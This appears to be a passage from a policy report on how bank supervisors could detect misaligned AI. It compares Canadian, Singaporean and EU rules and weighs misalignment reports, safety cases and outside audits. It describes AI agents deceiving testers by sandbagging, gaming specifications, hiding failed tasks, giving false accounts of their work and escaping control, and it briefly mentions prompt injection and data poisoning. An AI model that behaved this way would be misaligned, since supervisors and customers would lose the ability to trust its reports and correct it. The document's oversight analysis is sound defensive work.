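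Redeeming brought a small but certain return. Staying could pay more, but it paid nothing if the fund failed. The result depended on economic fundamentals, meaning the strength of the economy behind the fund, and on what the other investors did:

- When fundamentals were weak, the fund became insolvent whatever the investors did.
- When fundamentals were strong, the fund could survive even if everyone redeemed, so nobody had a good reason to leave.
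- In between, economic theory allows two outcomes. Everyone may stay, or everyone may leave because they expect the others to.

Some of the investors used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that learns the value of each action by trial and error. Others were large language models, which reasoned from a written description of the situation. When fundamentals were strong, every Q-learning investor redeemed and no language model did. When fundamentals were intermediate, the language models were unpredictable, with some redeeming and others staying invested.

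The Q-learning investors ran because of what psychologists call the hot stove effect. Suppose redeeming pays £1, while staying invested pays £1.20 with a probability of 95% and otherwise nothing, an average of £1.14. An algorithm has learned this average and gives each new result a weight of one fifth, so one failure cuts its estimate to 91p. Because that is less than £1, the algorithm starts redeeming and no longer gets the good results that would correct its estimate. A similar effect made the trading algorithms that Dou and colleagues simulated more profitable, but here it leaves every investor worse off.

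The language models had not learned from past losses, so the hot stove effect did not apply to them. They were identical and had the same instructions, but they disagreed because they formed different beliefs about what the others would do. When the researchers gave each model a private, slightly inaccurate signal about the economy, their beliefs became more similar and they took the same action. The signals had no effect on the Q-learning investors.

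A supervisor who knew only that a fund's customers used "AI" could therefore prepare for the wrong problem. But a neutral duty to withstand heavy withdrawals would be right in both cases. One remedy that Anand and colleagues suggest, a circuit breaker that curbs selling during market turmoil, is neutral too. They also suggest that financial firms may need to know whether and how their customers use AI.

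The experiment is a simplified game, and real trading systems are more complex than Q-learning. Developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning, so the two kinds of AI are less distinct than they were in the simulation. The researchers identified the language models' beliefs from their written reasoning, which does not always reflect how a model decided. The results give supervisors a good reason to ask what kind of AI a firm relies on, but they only weakly support writing separate duties for each kind.

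International bodies are weighing the same question. In June the Financial Stability Board singled out AI agents because their risks can "materialise at great speed", according to The Business Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). Its consultation asked whether its recommended practices struck the right balance between addressing all forms of AI and addressing newer ones, according to *Response to Consultation* by IMDA, a Singaporean agency.

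### Canada, Singapore and the European Union

Canada's banking and insurance supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), names AI in its rules but keeps it within ordinary model risk management. OSFI published the final *Guideline E-23* on 11 September 2025, according to Blakes' *OSFI releases final Guideline E-23 for model risk management and AI use*, and the guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027. It covers every federally regulated financial institution, including branches of foreign banks, and its definition of a model expressly includes AI methods. Firms complained that the definition was too broad, but OSFI deliberately kept it broad.

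OSFI's guideline names several features of AI that need attention, including autonomous decisions, "black box" methods and drift, in which a model's performance changes over time. A more autonomous model can get a higher risk rating and therefore a more thorough review. The guideline does not mention deception, sandbagging or loss of control.

OSFI's guideline would still help with some problems that SS1/23 leaves unclear. A change to a model's "supporting operational components" should prompt a review, and this could well include giving the complaint summariser a new email tool. Monitoring should cover version updates from outside the bank. Banks should also test that a model works as expected in the production environment. OSFI was probably thinking of faulty data connections, and an agent might still recognise such a test, but the bank would at least be checking the model where it will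 be used.

Singapore's guidelines are newer and apply to AI specifically. The MAS issued them on 7 October 2026 for all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* confirms that this includes generative AI and agents. Firms should meet the expectations on oversight and risk management systems from October 2027, and those on controls across an AI system's life cycle by October 2028.

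Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists four key expectations: clear accountability for AI risks, managing those risks throughout a system's life, managing risks from third-party AI, and an approach proportionate to the risk. None of the four mentions deception, sandbagging or loss of control. Techgoondu's *Singapore proposes AI oversight risk management guidelines for financial sector* (2025) includes prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) and data poisoning among the risks behind the 2025 draft. Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice* adds hallucinations (confident errors). Most of these risks are mistakes or outside attacks, and those categories don't cover an agent that hides a failed task.

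The MAS may yet go further, since it plans to consult firms in 2027 on what extra guidance they would find useful for agents (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*). It will probably meet some resistance, because ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for securities firms in Asia, had already objected that the draft was too broad and would burden low-impact tools.

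The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does name these failures. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Developers who sign that chapter must assess the risk of losing control of a model, and the code lists deception among the possible causes. They must also design their evaluations to reduce the chance that a model deceives the testers, for example by sandbagging.

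| Text | Status in December 2026 | Whom it covers | Deception, sandbagging and loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Canada's E-23** | Final; takes effect in May 2027 | Federally regulated financial institutions | Names none of them, but covers autonomous decisions |
| **Singapore's AI guidelines** | Final; take effect in stages in 2027 and 2028 | All financial institutions | None appears in the four key expectations |
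| **EU code, safety chapter** | In use since August 2025 | Developers of the most capable models who sign it | Names all three |

The EU code covers developers, while the texts that cover banks are less specific. The code is also meant for harm on a very large scale, and an agent that wrongly refuses 1,000 borrowers a payment break would fall far below that scale. Developers also send their reports to the EU's AI Office, not to bank supervisors.

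Even a code that names misalignment can leave incidents unreported. OpenAI, which signed the code, confirmed its role in an incident where AI agents filled a German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that the code sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but that the incident did not fit cleanly into either category. It also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks.

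### Misalignment reports

Supervisors could keep their technology-neutral duties but require more specific evidence. For example, they could have banks report misaligned behaviour even when it causes no loss. One model is OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing such behaviour. OpenAI published it on 16 September, along with six reports on cases from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company also began introducing a process for reporting safety problems internally.

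A bank could report each time an AI system gives a false account of its work, bypasses a control or uses an unapproved ability. This would cover the near misses that the new British incident rules leave out. Each report should include the model version, the instructions, what the system did and what it claimed it did. The bank should be able to correct the report later, because the first explanation may be wrong, as Anthropic's was.

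Such reports would cover deception, specification gaming and unauthorised actions, but only if someone noticed them. They would cover an emergent capability only if it became apparent, as the complaint summariser's did. They would rarely cover sandbagging, because a bank fooled by a test would have nothing to report.

Writing and reading the reports would take a modest amount of time. If 40 banks each filed two reports a month and spent ten hours on every report, each bank would spend 20 hours a month. The supervisor would receive 960 reports a year, which one person could read in a little over six months at an hour per report.

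Getting banks to be candid would be harder, since a bank that looks carefully for failures will report more of them than one that doesn't. American aviation has dealt with a similar problem since 1976 by having pilots send confidential reports of their mistakes to NASA, which does not regulate them. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days. Bank supervisors could offer similar protection for prompt reports, except where customers lost money or managers ignored earlier warnings.

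### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required them for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people. The operator has to write the safety case, and the regulator looks for flaws in it.

The bank might claim that its payment-break agent wrongly refuses fewer than 1% of qualifying borrowers. Its 500 invented cases would not be enough to support that claim, so making a safety case would lead the bank to the question that SS1/23 leaves out, without any mention of sandbagging. Before launch, the bank could gather evidence by running the agent alongside staff. After launch, a random sample of 300 qualifying borrowers' cases with no wrong refusals could support the claim with 95% confidence.

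Safety cases work best for specification gaming and autonomous agency, because a bank can make claims about results that the agent is not rewarded for, or about how much money could leave before someone steps in. Safety cases can also cover deception if none of the evidence comes from the agent's own reports. For sandbagging, they would show that evidence is missing but could not provide it, except where the bank can check live decisions. They are weakest on emergent capabilities, because nobody can write a claim about an ability they haven't thought of.

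Checking 300 cases at half an hour each takes 150 hours per agent, not counting the time to write the argument. A bank with twenty important agents would need about two full-time reviewers for a year. Requiring this for a tool that drafts internal notes on a closed system would make little sense.

The larger danger is that the document becomes a formality. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had treated the work as a box-ticking exercise because they assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway". A bank that has already promised its shareholders savings from an agent could easily make the same assumption. Supervisors would need to reject weak cases sometimes, or banks would learn that supervisors accept any case.

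### Outside auditors

Auditors could examine the models at the companies that build them. Under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so some auditors may start work before they know what standard to apply.

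An auditor with access to a model's training could look for sandbagging in ways a bank can't, such as by retraining a copy of the model. It could also compare the developer's tests with logs of real use to find deception and specification gaming, and search for dangerous abilities more thoroughly than most banks. But it would learn little about what an agent can do inside a particular bank, because that depends on the permissions the bank grants.

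The audits would also have to last long enough to catch behaviour that appears only over time. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that short tests may miss such behaviour, for example when a model has long-term goals, conflicting instructions or tools.

Sharing audits would make them fairly cheap for banks. If an audit cost £2 million and the developer passed the whole cost on to forty banks equally, each would pay £50,000. If the developer released four versions a year and each needed a full audit, each bank would pay £200,000 a year. The banks would also need to see the results, which a voluntary commitment to hire an auditor does not guarantee.

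A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one. British supervisors can avoid this problem at banks by appointing the skilled person themselves, but they would normally need new powers to do so at an AI developer.

| Measure | Reaches best | Reaches in part | Mostly misses | Cost in the examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Misalignment reports from banks** | Deception, specification gaming and unauthorised actions that someone notices | Emergent capabilities | Sandbagging | 20 hours a month for each bank |
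| **Safety cases** | Specification gaming and autonomous agency | Deception and sandbagging | Emergent capabilities | 150 hours of checking for each agent, plus the writing |
| **Outside audits of developers** | Sandbagging, if auditors can retrain the model | Deception, specification gaming and emergent capabilities | Autonomous agency within a bank | £50,000 for each bank per audit |

Supervisors should probably start with misalignment reports, which cost little and need no new test. After a year of reports, they would know which kinds of agent fail most often and could ask for safety cases for those agents first.
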